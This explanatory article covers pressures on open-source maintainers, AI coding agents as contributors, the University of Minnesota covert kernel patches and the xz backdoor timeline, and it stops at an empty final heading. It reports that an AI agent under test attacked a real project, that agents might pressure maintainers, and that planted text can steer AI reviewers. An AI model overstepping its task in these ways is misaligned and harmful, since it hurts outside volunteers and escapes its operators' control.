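# Open-source maintainers as targets of AI agents and of covert research

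## How open-source projects decide which code to accept

Source code is the text that programmers write, and open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Most web servers and Android phones run on open-source software, and companies build commercial products with it. Most projects consider changes from anyone, including strangers. A project's maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes and release the software. Many widely used projects have only one maintainer, a volunteer working in their spare time.

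The decision about which code to accept protects everyone who later installs the software, so attackers have a reason to get around it. Some have spent years earning maintainers' trust so that they could misuse it. Academic researchers have sent maintainers flawed code without telling them, to see whether they would notice. AI agents are language models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps. They now send code too, and in 2026 some acted against maintainers directly.

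### From a stranger's patch to a user's computer

Suppose a stranger finds a fault in a library (code that other programs reuse) and writes a patch, or proposed change, to fix it. On a hosting site such as GitHub, the stranger submits the patch as a pull request, which includes a public discussion thread. Some older projects, including the Linux kernel, take patches by email instead.

Automated tests usually run next, building the program with the patch and checking that it still behaves as its developers expect. Tests only catch what somebody thought to test for, so a patch can pass all of them and still do something the developers don't want.

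Next, in code review, reviewers read and question a patch before the project accepts it. A reviewer may ask what the change is for, request a different approach, or not answer for weeks. Zorz wrote in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) that a person needs to read each pull request before it is accepted or rejected, though practice is looser than that. If the patch is accepted, a maintainer merges it into the project's code.

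At this point the change is public but has reached almost no one. Users get it when a maintainer makes a release, a numbered version packaged for installation. Ubuntu's *The foundations of software* explains that programmers usually develop libraries on a platform like GitHub and distribute them through package registries. The best-known registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Linux distributions such as Debian also collect releases from thousands of projects, build them and pass them on to their users. A library can also be installed as a dependency of another program, and the person installing that program may never learn the library's name.

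The file that users install can differ from the source code that reviewers read. A maintainer, or an automated service the maintainer controls, builds the release from the source and often adds generated files that were never in the public repository. Registries generally accept what an authorised account uploads without checking that it matches the source. Distributions then apply their own patches. The xz backdoor of 2024 reached the program that handles remote logins through such patches, according to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026). A backdoor is hidden code that gives an outsider access to the systems running the software. An attack that reaches its victims through software they already trust and install is called a supply-chain attack.

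Careful review of strangers' patches covers only some of the ways malicious code can enter a project. Chiang, in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026), points out that the malicious releases in the xz case and in Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected npm packages, both came from developer accounts that their projects already trusted. Chiang concludes that limits on who may open a pull request, which GitHub now offers, help with the volume of submissions but do little about trust. In Chiang's view, projects lack review capacity and management of permissions.

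### Why maintainers are exposed

Open-source projects have little capacity to review code because they have so few reviewers. The blog Open Source Security (2025) found that about 7 million of the 11.8 million projects catalogued by ecosyste.ms had a single maintainer. The catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million, so most projects with a known count have just one. Many of those projects presumably have hardly any users, but about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month also had a single maintainer.

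The evidence conflicts for the most downloaded packages. Open Source Security found that one of ten packages with more than a billion monthly downloads had a lone maintainer. *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), by Commit, a company that scores packages for trustworthiness, reports a lone maintainer for seven of the ten most downloaded. The two counts were made less than a year apart, which is little time for so many packages to change maintainers, and they may use different definitions of a maintainer. The figure for the larger group of packages is safer to rely on.

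Counts of this kind also depend on who formally holds a maintainer's role, which is a poor guide to who does the work. To measure the work itself, a Reddit user posting as Mastbubbles downloaded the history of 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers rely on, and counted everyone who made ten or more changes in the year to 7 October 2026. Linux Stans reported that 11 of the 23 had only one or two such contributors. One of the 11 is the time zone database that at least four billion phones use to work out local time. Paul Eggert, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 218 of its 251 changes that year, in his spare time. The xz project again has one regular contributor. The count gives a fair idea of how thin the staffing is, but one person chose the projects, and the threshold is crude because a mature program may need few changes and someone who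 reviews a great deal but writes little would not be counted.

It is harder to establish how many maintainers are paid. In mid-2024 the company Tidelift surveyed more than 400 maintainers and gave the main result in the title of its write-up, *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. The figure depended on how the question was worded, since only 47% said they had no income when the same survey listed possible sources. In the 2026 count of 23 projects, eight, including xz and the time zone database, had no grant or sponsorship in any of the public funding sources that the author checked. The count doesn't show whether an employer pays for some of the hours.

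Sonar's *maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of surveyed maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it; 38% complained that the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) warns that participation in open source is growing faster than the supply of maintainers who feel responsible for a project, and predicts that the gap will widen as new developers arrive. A tired maintainer is very glad of an offer of help from a competent stranger.

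Maintainers seldom know who is behind a pull request, because most projects don't check the identity of the person using the account. Debian is an exception. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* describes how a would-be Debian developer has to read through a manual, find a mentor and meet a maintainer in person who can vouch for them. The article contrasts this with the early years of npm, when developers commonly shared publishing rights with other contributors. A popular 2013 blog post by the developer Felix Geisendörfer recommended giving anyone who sent a pull request the right to change the project's code. Dominic Tarr, who handed a package to a volunteer who turned out to be malicious, recalled that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

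Maintainers judge contributors by their past work rather than their identity. If someone's last twenty patches were good, maintainers review the next one more quickly, and after a year or two they may give that person the right to merge code. This is reasonable, because past work is the evidence maintainers have. But a patient attacker can also gain trust by doing useful work, and can add sockpuppet accounts, which are false identities that pose as independent people to support their operator.

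A record of contributions also has value outside the project, for instance to recruiters. The maintainer Neil, in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" and complains that people now use AI to find projects, find faults in them and send fixes, without using the software or caring about it. Neil admits that this complaint is partly cynical and that some contributors are sincere. But if a language model can produce a respectable history with little effort, maintainers can learn less about a person from past work than they used to.

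### AI agents as contributors

Widely used coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent. Such agents can create branches, open pull requests and review code, according to *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026). A developer typically gives the agent a task in a sentence or two, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and describes the change. Other agents have a wider remit. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets almost anyone search projects for faults and submit reports without a person involved in each step.

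The share of submitted code that comes from agents varies with the sample. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub, in data as of 1 December 2026. The same firm's tracker, *Agent Trends*, showed 21% at the end of October. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million repositories, using the Open Source Security Foundation's list of critical software, and found that agent co-authorship rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

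All of these figures rely on marks that agents leave, so they are closer to a minimum than to a total. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and an agent named Devin work through their own bot accounts, but a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the developer who started the agent, so a maintainer may see only a human's name. Nor can maintainers rely on contributors to disclose their use of AI. Vanderose's *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that senders had disclosed using AI in 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Careful contributors may well disclose it more often.

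Much of this traffic, though, never goes to a stranger for review. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java repositories, of which 18,375 (16%) had an agent's support. The median repository had three stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and three people opening pull requests. Developers merged the agent-supported changes after a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the rest. This speed suggests that people were more often accepting work from agents they had launched themselves than reviewing patches from outsiders.

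In October 2026 the Linux Foundation reported in *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* that 59% of maintainers surveyed had seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. Maintainers also estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality machine output. Rudra notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* (2026) that this estimate isn't based on a count of pull requests and comes from 111 respondents, whom the foundation recruited largely through its own newsletters and social channels. In the same survey, 26% of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted contributions. Zorz reports that the others mostly trust contributors they know or read the code themselves.

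When an AI agent opens a pull request, the reviewer is often a single person or another agent. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 pull requests that agents had opened between May and July 2025 and found that a single developer usually handled each one, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people within repositories that receive both. It found that 71% of the agents' pull requests got some review. Of those reviewed, 58% were reviewed only by other AI agents and 8% only by humans. For pull requests by people, the human-only share was 25%. These numbers may understate how often people read the changes, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

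Using AI to prepare or review a pull request also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an AI system will read it to make the system follow their instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as the same kind of input, and does not always distinguish between them. Planted text might reach a contributor's agent through a project's documentation, or a maintainer's AI reviewer through the patch it is checking. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use AI tools to help vet contributions.

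Agents can also attack computer systems. To measure how well they do it, developers and governments use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The agent gets a goal, such as obtaining a particular file, and the testers record how far it gets. The testers own the machines on the range, so breaking into them harms nobody. But if the agent can also reach the internet, the safety of everyone outside the range depends on other barriers or on the agent keeping to its task.

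### Three ways to become a target

An attacker can target a maintainer to get harmful code into a project or to gain control of its releases. The xz backdoor is the best-known example. The attacker may use an AI agent, but this does not change the intent.

An agent's out-of-scope action, meaning anything it does to systems or people outside its assigned task, requires no such intent. An agent asked to fix a fault or pass a test might pressure a maintainer to reach that goal, or try to get code into a project that wasn't part of the assignment. The effect on the maintainer is much the same as in an attack, but it may be that no person chose the target, and no one else may know what happened until the maintainer complains.

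In a study, researchers choose a maintainer to learn something, such as how often reviewers catch a planted flaw. They may ask for consent first. In a covert test, they do not tell reviewers about the study beforehand, because people who expect a planted flaw read code differently. The University of Minnesota's patches to the Linux kernel raised the question of whether that reason justifies the secrecy.

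An attacker, an AI agent and a covert researcher can look identical to a maintainer. Each may appear as an unfamiliar account with a plausible patch and perhaps some impatient messages, and each takes the same unpaid hours to deal with. They differ in who can prevent the harm. Security measures are the main defence against an attacker, but an agent's operator can restrict what it can access, and researchers can change their design or drop the study.

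The categories can also overlap. When an institute tests an AI agent, the test's designers may see no reason to ask how it would affect volunteers on an unrelated project, because the subject of the test is the model. But an agent that leaves its task can still reach them. In July 2026, an agent under test by the UK's AI Security Institute attacked a real open-source project, making its maintainers an unintended part of the experiment.

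## The University of Minnesota's covert patches to the Linux kernel, 2020 to 2021

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel under false names to see whether its reviewers would approve them. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system that controls the hardware and runs all other programs, and billions of devices use it. The reviewers were the experiment's intended subjects, but nobody had told them. In April 2021 a senior maintainer banned the whole university from contributing, and more than 80 developers then re-read patches that its researchers had sent over several years.

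### The study

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu asked whether someone with no standing in a project could get a security flaw into it by sending what looked like a small, helpful fix. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a change recorded in the project's history). They expected this to work because anyone may send a patch, the kernel is too complex for a reviewer to follow every consequence of a change, and overloaded maintainers turn down patches that only guard against possible future flaws.

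To test this, Wu and Lu prepared three patches of fewer than five lines each. Each dealt with a real but minor fault but was also meant to create a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Attackers can sometimes exploit such a flaw to take control of a system, although Wu and Lu acknowledge that theirs may not have been exploitable. They emailed the patches under a false identity and asked the kernel community for feedback.

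The safeguard relied on the gap between a maintainer's approval of a patch and the merge. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct fix. Wu and Lu report that in all three cases the maintainers agreed not to apply the patches and the flawed code never went beyond the email exchange.

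This plan worked only if the maintainer replied before merging the patch and read the follow-up message in time, and if nobody else who received the patch used it. The researchers controlled none of these things, so the plan made an accident unlikely but not impossible.

Wu and Lu concluded that a malicious contributor could realistically plant flaws in the kernel in this way. They suggested that projects check contributors' identities, use better tools to analyse and test patches, and accept some preventive fixes. They also proposed that contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose. Such a promise would do little to stop an attacker, but Wu and Lu thought it would make honest contributors more alert to bugs they might introduce.

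Much of the evidence in the paper came from the kernel's public history and required no deception. Wu and Lu collected 138 catalogued vulnerabilities that small, well-meant patches had introduced. They also compared use-after-free flaws that reviewers blocked between January 2015 and August 2020 with flaws that reviewers missed and that were found later. Reviewers blocked 57% of the flaws in a baseline group but only 19% in the hardest category. Wu and Lu treat these rates as upper limits, since some of the missed flaws are presumably still undiscovered. The rates also describe honest mistakes, whereas an attacker would be deliberately trying to get flaws past review.

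The covert test was supposed to show that the danger was practical. Three patches can show that something is possible, but they provide very little evidence of how often it happens. If kernel reviewers approve half of all such patches, there is a one in eight chance that they approve all three, and the same chance that they reject all three. If they approve only 30%, they will still reject all three about a third of the time. Three approvals or three rejections are therefore compatible with a wide range of true approval rates.

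The patches were also atypical. Wu and Lu picked them from a long list of candidates because they expected reviewers to have trouble with them. They did not send a matching set of sound patches from equally unknown accounts, so their results don't show whether a reviewer who rejected a flawed patch had noticed something wrong or was just wary of a stranger.

### What happened to each patch

The published accounts give different numbers of patches. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers who advise the non-profit that supports Linux, did the most thorough investigation and published its report on 5 May 2021. Machek (2021), a kernel developer replying to the report on the mailing list, quotes its list of five messages sent under false identities, dated 4 August, 9 August, 20 August (two messages) and 21 August 2020.

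The researchers also counted five when they disclosed their work to the kernel community. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, summarised the disclosure in an article that Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reproduces at length. The five came from two sockpuppet accounts:

- Three patches contained real flaws.
- One was meant to contain a flaw, but the researchers made a mistake and the patch was valid.
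- One was an ordinary bug fix that somebody had sent from the wrong account.

The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the study consisted of four patches sent between 9 and 21 August, one of them valid, and that everything the university's researchers sent before 9 August was in good faith. The message of 4 August falls outside the study's dates, so it is almost certainly the ordinary bug fix. If so, the two counts agree.

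The accounts of how the reviewers responded are harder to reconcile. Wu and Lu describe a procedure in which the researchers stop a flawed patch after a maintainer approves it. According to LWN's summary, maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, "though the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question". That wording implies that at least one reviewer spotted the planted flaw and at least one rejected a patch for another reason. The university also says that reviewers stopped the patches during review.

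If that is right, the experiment supports the paper's conclusion much less strongly than the paper suggests. In the comments under *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), a kernel developer posting as wtarreau argued that the researchers had shown that the process works. That claim is also too strong, because three rejections are as small a sample as three approvals, and a reviewer who rejects a patch over its style or purpose has not found the flaw. As Wu and Lu point out, an attacker could address the objection and resend the patch, or try another one.

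Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, told a reporter that one patch from the study reached the kernel's repositories but did no harm. It may have been one of the two harmless patches. If it was the misdirected bug fix, the accounts are consistent, because the university doesn't count that patch as part of the study. If it was the patch that turned out to be valid by accident, the university is wrong to say that all four patches stopped at review. Either way, the Board, the university and the researchers agree that none of the planted flaws entered the kernel.

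### The ethics board and the conference

The first objections came well before the ban. In November 2020 one of the researchers announced on Twitter that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security, had accepted the paper. Four security specialists then wrote to the conference's chairs: Morten Linderud of the Arch Linux security team, Santiago Torres-Arias of Purdue University, Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society and René Mayrhofer of Johannes Kepler University. They argued in their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the researchers had experimented on people and that there was no sign that an ethics board (known in the United States as an institutional review board) had approved the work.

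The signatories quoted the author's answer on Twitter: "No, we did not." The author described the work as a normal bug-patching process in which the researchers had split a bug fix into two steps.

The researchers applied to the university's ethics board after they had sent the patches and the criticism had begun. Wu and Lu report that the board reviewed the procedures, decided that the study was not research on people and issued a formal letter of exemption. Their reasons for this view were that the study examined the patching process and not the behaviour of individuals, that they collected no personal data, and that they had sent the emails to a community. They also obscured the code examples in the paper so that readers could not trace the maintainers involved.

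These reasons do not fit the experiment very well. Someone still has to read a patch sent to a community, and for a given part of the kernel that usually means a handful of known people. Wu and Lu wanted to observe whether one of those people would approve the patch. Hiding the maintainers' names protects their privacy, but the researchers still deceived them and used their time. The decision is also confusing, because Wu and Lu describe it both as a finding that the study was not research on people and as an exemption. Under US rules, a study that is not research on people falls outside the board's remit, whereas an exempt study does involve people but carries so little risk that it can skip full review.

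In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), Mayrhofer later argued that the study was plainly research on people, that wasted time counts as harm, and that a research group must not decide for itself whether such an experiment is ethical. Another reader, posting as epa, thought the comparison with medical experiments was exaggerated. epa argued that, by the same logic, a shop would need an ethics committee's approval to vary its prices and see what happened to sales. Mayrhofer replied that universities work under stricter rules than businesses, partly because the public pays for them.

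In the same discussion, a kernel developer posting as tytso suggested that money may also have affected how the university described the study. The developer wrote that the US National Science Foundation had funded the work, and suggested that if the university conceded that the study was research on people, it might have to return the grant and its ethics board would be in trouble. The university did call the project "inappropriately designed" and "ill-conceived", but it did not concede that the ethics board had made the wrong decision.

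The letter asked the conference to reconsider its acceptance of the paper, but when the dispute broke out in April 2021, the paper was still due to be presented in May. David A. Wheeler, another commenter on LWN's article, reported that the IEEE, the engineering association behind the conference, later said the paper did not follow its ethical guidelines. By then the authors had withdrawn it.

### The ban of April 2021

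On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, another researcher at Minnesota, sent the patch that set off the ban, a change to the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. The patch was not part of the study. Edge reports that one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. On 20 April Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop sending patches known to be invalid, and accused Pakki's professor of "playing around with the review process" to produce a paper.

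Pakki replied that the patches came from a new static analyser, a program that searches source code for likely faults without running it, and that the tool was obviously not very accurate. Neowin's *Linux bans University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches* quotes the message, in which Pakki also called the accusations close to slander and said that such treatment intimidated beginners. Kroah-Hartman did not believe the explanation, because the group had already admitted to sending flawed patches on purpose and had now sent more that were obviously wrong.

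Kroah-Hartman then prepared 190 reversions (patches that undo earlier ones) and listed another 68 changes that needed individual attention. Maintainers were to reject anything from a university address unless the sender could prove that it was a valid fix. The Department of Computer Science and Engineering responded within a day. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the department's leaders had learned the details of the study only that day, 21 April. They suspended the research and promised to investigate the method and how it had been approved.

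Kroah-Hartman turned out to be wrong about Pakki's patches. The university says its researchers sent five patches on 6 April, all in good faith, though it calls them superfluous and poor. LWN came to the same view. On 22 April, Cook (2021) wrote for the Technical Advisory Board that the vast majority of the university's patches appeared to be in good faith.

The suspicion was still understandable, because the researchers had used false identities the year before and had not publicly said which patches were part of the study. Leon Romanovsky, another kernel developer, had also just looked at four of Pakki's accepted patches and concluded that three of them added security holes.

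The scope of the ban is harder to defend. Viro (2021), a long-standing kernel developer, called it nonsense to tell maintainers not to bother checking whether a patch from the university was valid, and pointed out that the university was much bigger than the group involved. The ban also could not have stopped a repeat of the experiment, because the covert patches had come from Gmail accounts. It mainly put pressure on the university, which acted quickly.

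### The re-review

Kroah-Hartman first intended to remove the university's patches and then restore any that proved useful. This was impractical because many of them fixed real faults that would return if the patches were removed, so developers checked the patches one by one. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* gives the final figures from the Board's report.

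| Result of the re-review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Sound | 349 |
| Faulty and still in need of repair | 39 |
| Faulty, but later changes had already fixed the problem | 25 |
| Obsolete, because the code concerned had left the kernel | 12 |
| Sound, and older than the research group | 9 |
| Sound, but removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

The reviewers found no sign of malice in any of these commits, but they found faults in 64 of them, or 15%. LWN's editor noted that nearly all of the university's patches addressed a real problem, though often one that users would seldom encounter. Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches* reports that Kroah-Hartman sent the resulting reversions and fixes in time for version 5.13 of the kernel.

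The re-review is better evidence of how well kernel maintainers catch mistakes than the covert test is. Over several years, they had accepted 64 faulty changes from contributors who were trying to help, and 39 of the faults were still there at the time of the re-review. It is unclear whether this is a poor record for the kernel, since nobody re-read a similar number of other people's commits with the same suspicion. The faults also varied in seriousness, so the 15% is not a rate of security flaws.

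The work involved over 80 developers, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, and Wheeler counted 85 names in the Board's report. This was far more work than reviewing five short patches, and people disagreed about who had caused the extra work. One reader of LWN's article, dvrabel, blamed Kroah-Hartman for deciding alone to impose it on other maintainers, and thought that such cases should go to the Board first. Another, dottedmag, replied that a project's first duty is to its users, and that it should remove anything suspicious until someone has cleared it.

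After a contributor has admitted to deception, somebody has to check that contributor's other work, and the researchers could have made this much easier by publishing a list of the covert patches at the start. But they had sent their flawed patches in 2020 from non-university accounts, and it was Kroah-Hartman who chose to treat hundreds of older patches from the university as suspect.

Machek asked on the mailing list whether the kernel developers now owed the university an apology. As late as 29 April, Kroah-Hartman had still written in his notes on the reversions that people at university addresses had submitted commits in "bad faith". In a reply that Machek quotes, Cook agreed that the wording should have distinguished more clearly between malicious changes and valid fixes.

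### The authors' defence and the maintainers' complaints

Lu defended the study in a note on a personal web page, which Edge quotes. Lu wrote that the experiment had put no bugs into any open-source software and affected no users, that the ethics board had exempted it, and that it had fixed three real bugs. The re-review supports the central claim, that none of the planted flaws reached users. The exemption is weaker support, for the reasons given above. The three fixes were a small benefit that the researchers could have provided without planting any flaws.

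The maintainers complained most often about the time they lost. Wu and Lu acknowledged in their paper that the experiment would take up some of the maintainers' time, and they kept the patches very short for that reason. But a short patch can still take a lot of work to review. As wtarreau explained, a reviewer who wants to be certain that a fix is right must repeat the analysis that its author was supposed to have done. According to a reader of LWN's article, the Board's report also mentions a reviewer who spent time trying to mentor the fake contributor, which might otherwise have gone to a real newcomer.

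Other maintainers were more worried about trust. Guenter Roeck, a kernel developer whom Edge quotes, wrote that the rule for judging contributions had changed from "assume the contribution is well-intended" to "assume the contribution is malicious". Roeck also expected to accept fewer minor fixes from strangers. If many maintainers did the same, much of the harm from the study would fall on honest newcomers. Trust also saves work, and in wtarreau's view Linux would barely have got past its early versions if everyone had to redo everyone else's analysis.

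Kernel developers already knew that this trust was misplaced, which weakens one possible defense of the study, that it was better for them to learn this from academics than from criminals. Wu and Lu themselves describe flawed patches as a known problem in the community, and the developers they contacted said they knew patches could introduce further bugs. Measuring how large the problem was would have added something, but the experiment's sample was too small for that.

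The signatories of the letter to the conference were also concerned about users. Projects often copy fixes automatically from the main version of a program into older versions still in use, so a flawed patch could spread to those versions and the later correction might not follow. They added that members of the kernel's core team had not known about the study and could not easily assess its effects, since nothing in public marked the patches as malicious. None of the planted flaws got far enough to spread this way, but neither the signatories nor the kernel's developers could have known that in December 2020, because the researchers had not given them the information they needed to check.

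Wu and Lu told individual maintainers about the flaws, and they say they reported their findings to the community before submitting the paper. That is less than a full debriefing, in which researchers tell people after a study that they were deceived, and why. In April 2021, eight months after the last covert patch, the Linux Foundation still had to ask for a complete list of the patches.

The maintainers' last complaint was that nobody had agreed to take part, and the researchers came to accept this criticism. In an open letter of 24 April 2021, which AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches* reproduces, they wrote that they had made a mistake by not finding a way to consult the community and get permission. They also accepted, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, that it was hurtful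 to make the community a subject of research without its knowledge. They still insisted that they had never meant to harm the kernel, and that the 190 patches Kroah-Hartman wanted to revert had nothing to do with the study.

### The settlement and the kernel's rules for researchers

Das (2021), in *The Linux Kernel Team May Not Be Entirely Happy*, reported that the apology had left the kernel's developers unsatisfied. The day before the apology, the Linux Foundation had sent the university a list of demands, including full disclosure of the covert patches and withdrawal of the paper. The researchers met both demands within days. The withdrawn paper lost its place in the conference but remains easy to find online.

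In its report of 5 May, the Board recommended a process for checking patches internally before they go to the kernel community, and proposed writing a guide to good practice with researchers. Representatives of the university and the foundation met on 6 May. The university then confirmed the Board's findings and added that a visiting student had used another Gmail account to send four patches for bugs found by a tool, and that maintainers had merged none of them. Cook accepted the university's renewed apology on 9 May and thanked its researchers for their earlier fixes. Cook noted that many researchers study Linux but few take the trouble to send patches for what they find.

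The Linux kernel's documentation now includes *Researcher Guidelines* for academics, which welcome research on the code and on anything else the community publishes. Researchers may study public mailing lists and the history of changes without asking, provided they follow normal research ethics. Participation in research on developers, however, must be "distinctly opt-in". Anyone who wants to study developers' behaviour by interacting with them must get each developer's explicit agreement and tell them everything about the study.

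Under these rules, Wu and Lu could still have done the historical part of their work, including the comparison between flaws that reviewers had blocked and flaws that got through, but they could not have sent the covert patches. Getting permission from a few senior maintainers without telling the reviewers would not have been enough, because the guidelines require the consent of each developer who takes part.

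## The xz backdoor, 2021 to 2024

The Minnesota researchers sent their flawed patches to the kernel as strangers, so each patch needed a maintainer's approval. In the xz attack, which began about a year later, the attacker first became a maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and gained the authority to make releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it by chance about five weeks later while measuring something else.

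xz is a set of programs and a library for compressing files. Lasse Collin started the project in 2005 and ran it as an unpaid hobby. The attacker's real target was OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had patched it to work with systemd, which starts and stops a Linux system's services, and systemd's library loaded the one from xz. On those distributions, anyone who controlled xz could change how logins worked without sending a single patch to OpenSSH's developers. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, think the attacker probably chose xz for this link, and because one developer ran it with only a small community around the project.

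### Useful patches and impatient messages

Russ Cox, a Google engineer who led the development of the Go programming language, compiled the public record in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, adding a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, which Cox considers harmless even in hindsight. Collin began merging them early in 2022.

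In April 2022 other accounts started to complain. One named Jigar Kumar wrote that patches "spend years on this mailing list", although Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's. On 19 May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping in private and might have a bigger role in future.

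The messages then became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that "the current maintainer lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin denied this but said that long-term mental health problems had left him little capacity for the work, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions because "the community desires more". On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

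Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppet accounts. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, and they did not return to the mailing list. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the list during this period, six of whom never posted there at any other time. But they found no direct link between the accounts, so the evidence is circumstantial.

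Cox writes that the pressure campaign worked, but Jia Tan might have become a maintainer without the other accounts, though perhaps not as soon. Collin was short of time, a competent person was offering help, and Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst of the messages arrived.

### How Jia Tan gained control

Collin never handed over the project in a single step. Cox's timeline gives these dates:

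| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan joins the project's organisation on GitHub |
| 30 November 2022 | Bug reports start going to an address that Collin and Jia Tan share |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly, and so has permission to do so by this date |
| 11 January 2023 | Collin makes version 5.4.1, the last release from Collin before the attack |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan makes version 5.4.2 |
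| 20 March 2023 | Jia Tan arranges to receive the bugs that Google's automated testing service finds in xz |
| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's website to GitHub and gains control of it |

Przymus and Durieux differ on some details. They date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022 and say that Jia Tan created the GitHub organisation. Collin says in the statement *xz backdoor* (2024) that Jia Tan only ever had access to what the project kept on GitHub, and that only Collin could change the main website or the older copy of the code hosted there.

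Much of Jia Tan's work was real maintenance. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits the account with more than 500 patches across several projects. Przymus and Durieux found that documentation and translations made up most of the account's contribution to xz. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

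Collin kept reviewing Jia Tan's work after sharing control. After the attack, Collin reread the changes one by one and published review notes on the Tukaani project's website. Most entries read "OK". Others describe a memory leak that Collin had repaired, a change that Collin disliked and reverted within days, and additions that Collin thought useless but accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting. The relationship looks like an ordinary one between two programmers working together. Collin found eight malicious commits among nearly three years of contributions, and all eight were from 2024.

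### The backdoored releases

In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a feature that made xz slightly faster, and the backdoor later relied on it. Cox notes that the change could have been innocent by itself, but that Jansen left no other trace online until March 2024, when the account returned to promote the backdoored version. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether Jansen was part of the attack.

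Jia Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the project on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. Debian added that version to its unstable edition, which receives new software first, on 26 February. Jia Tan also wrote to a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora 40.

Within days, users of the Gentoo distribution reported crashes, which seem to have come from a real bug in Jansen's feature. On 4 March, the backdoor began to cause errors on Red Hat's distributions in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan published a fake fix as a distraction, changed the backdoor to stop the errors, and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March.

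The attacker may also have been hurrying to get ahead of a change in systemd, as the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading the one from xz, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The systemd maintainers merged the proposal on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would no longer have reached OpenSSH. Cox calls Beaumont's suggestion pure speculation, although it would help explain why the first version had visible faults.

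On 25 March Jansen asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and several other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

### Freund's discovery

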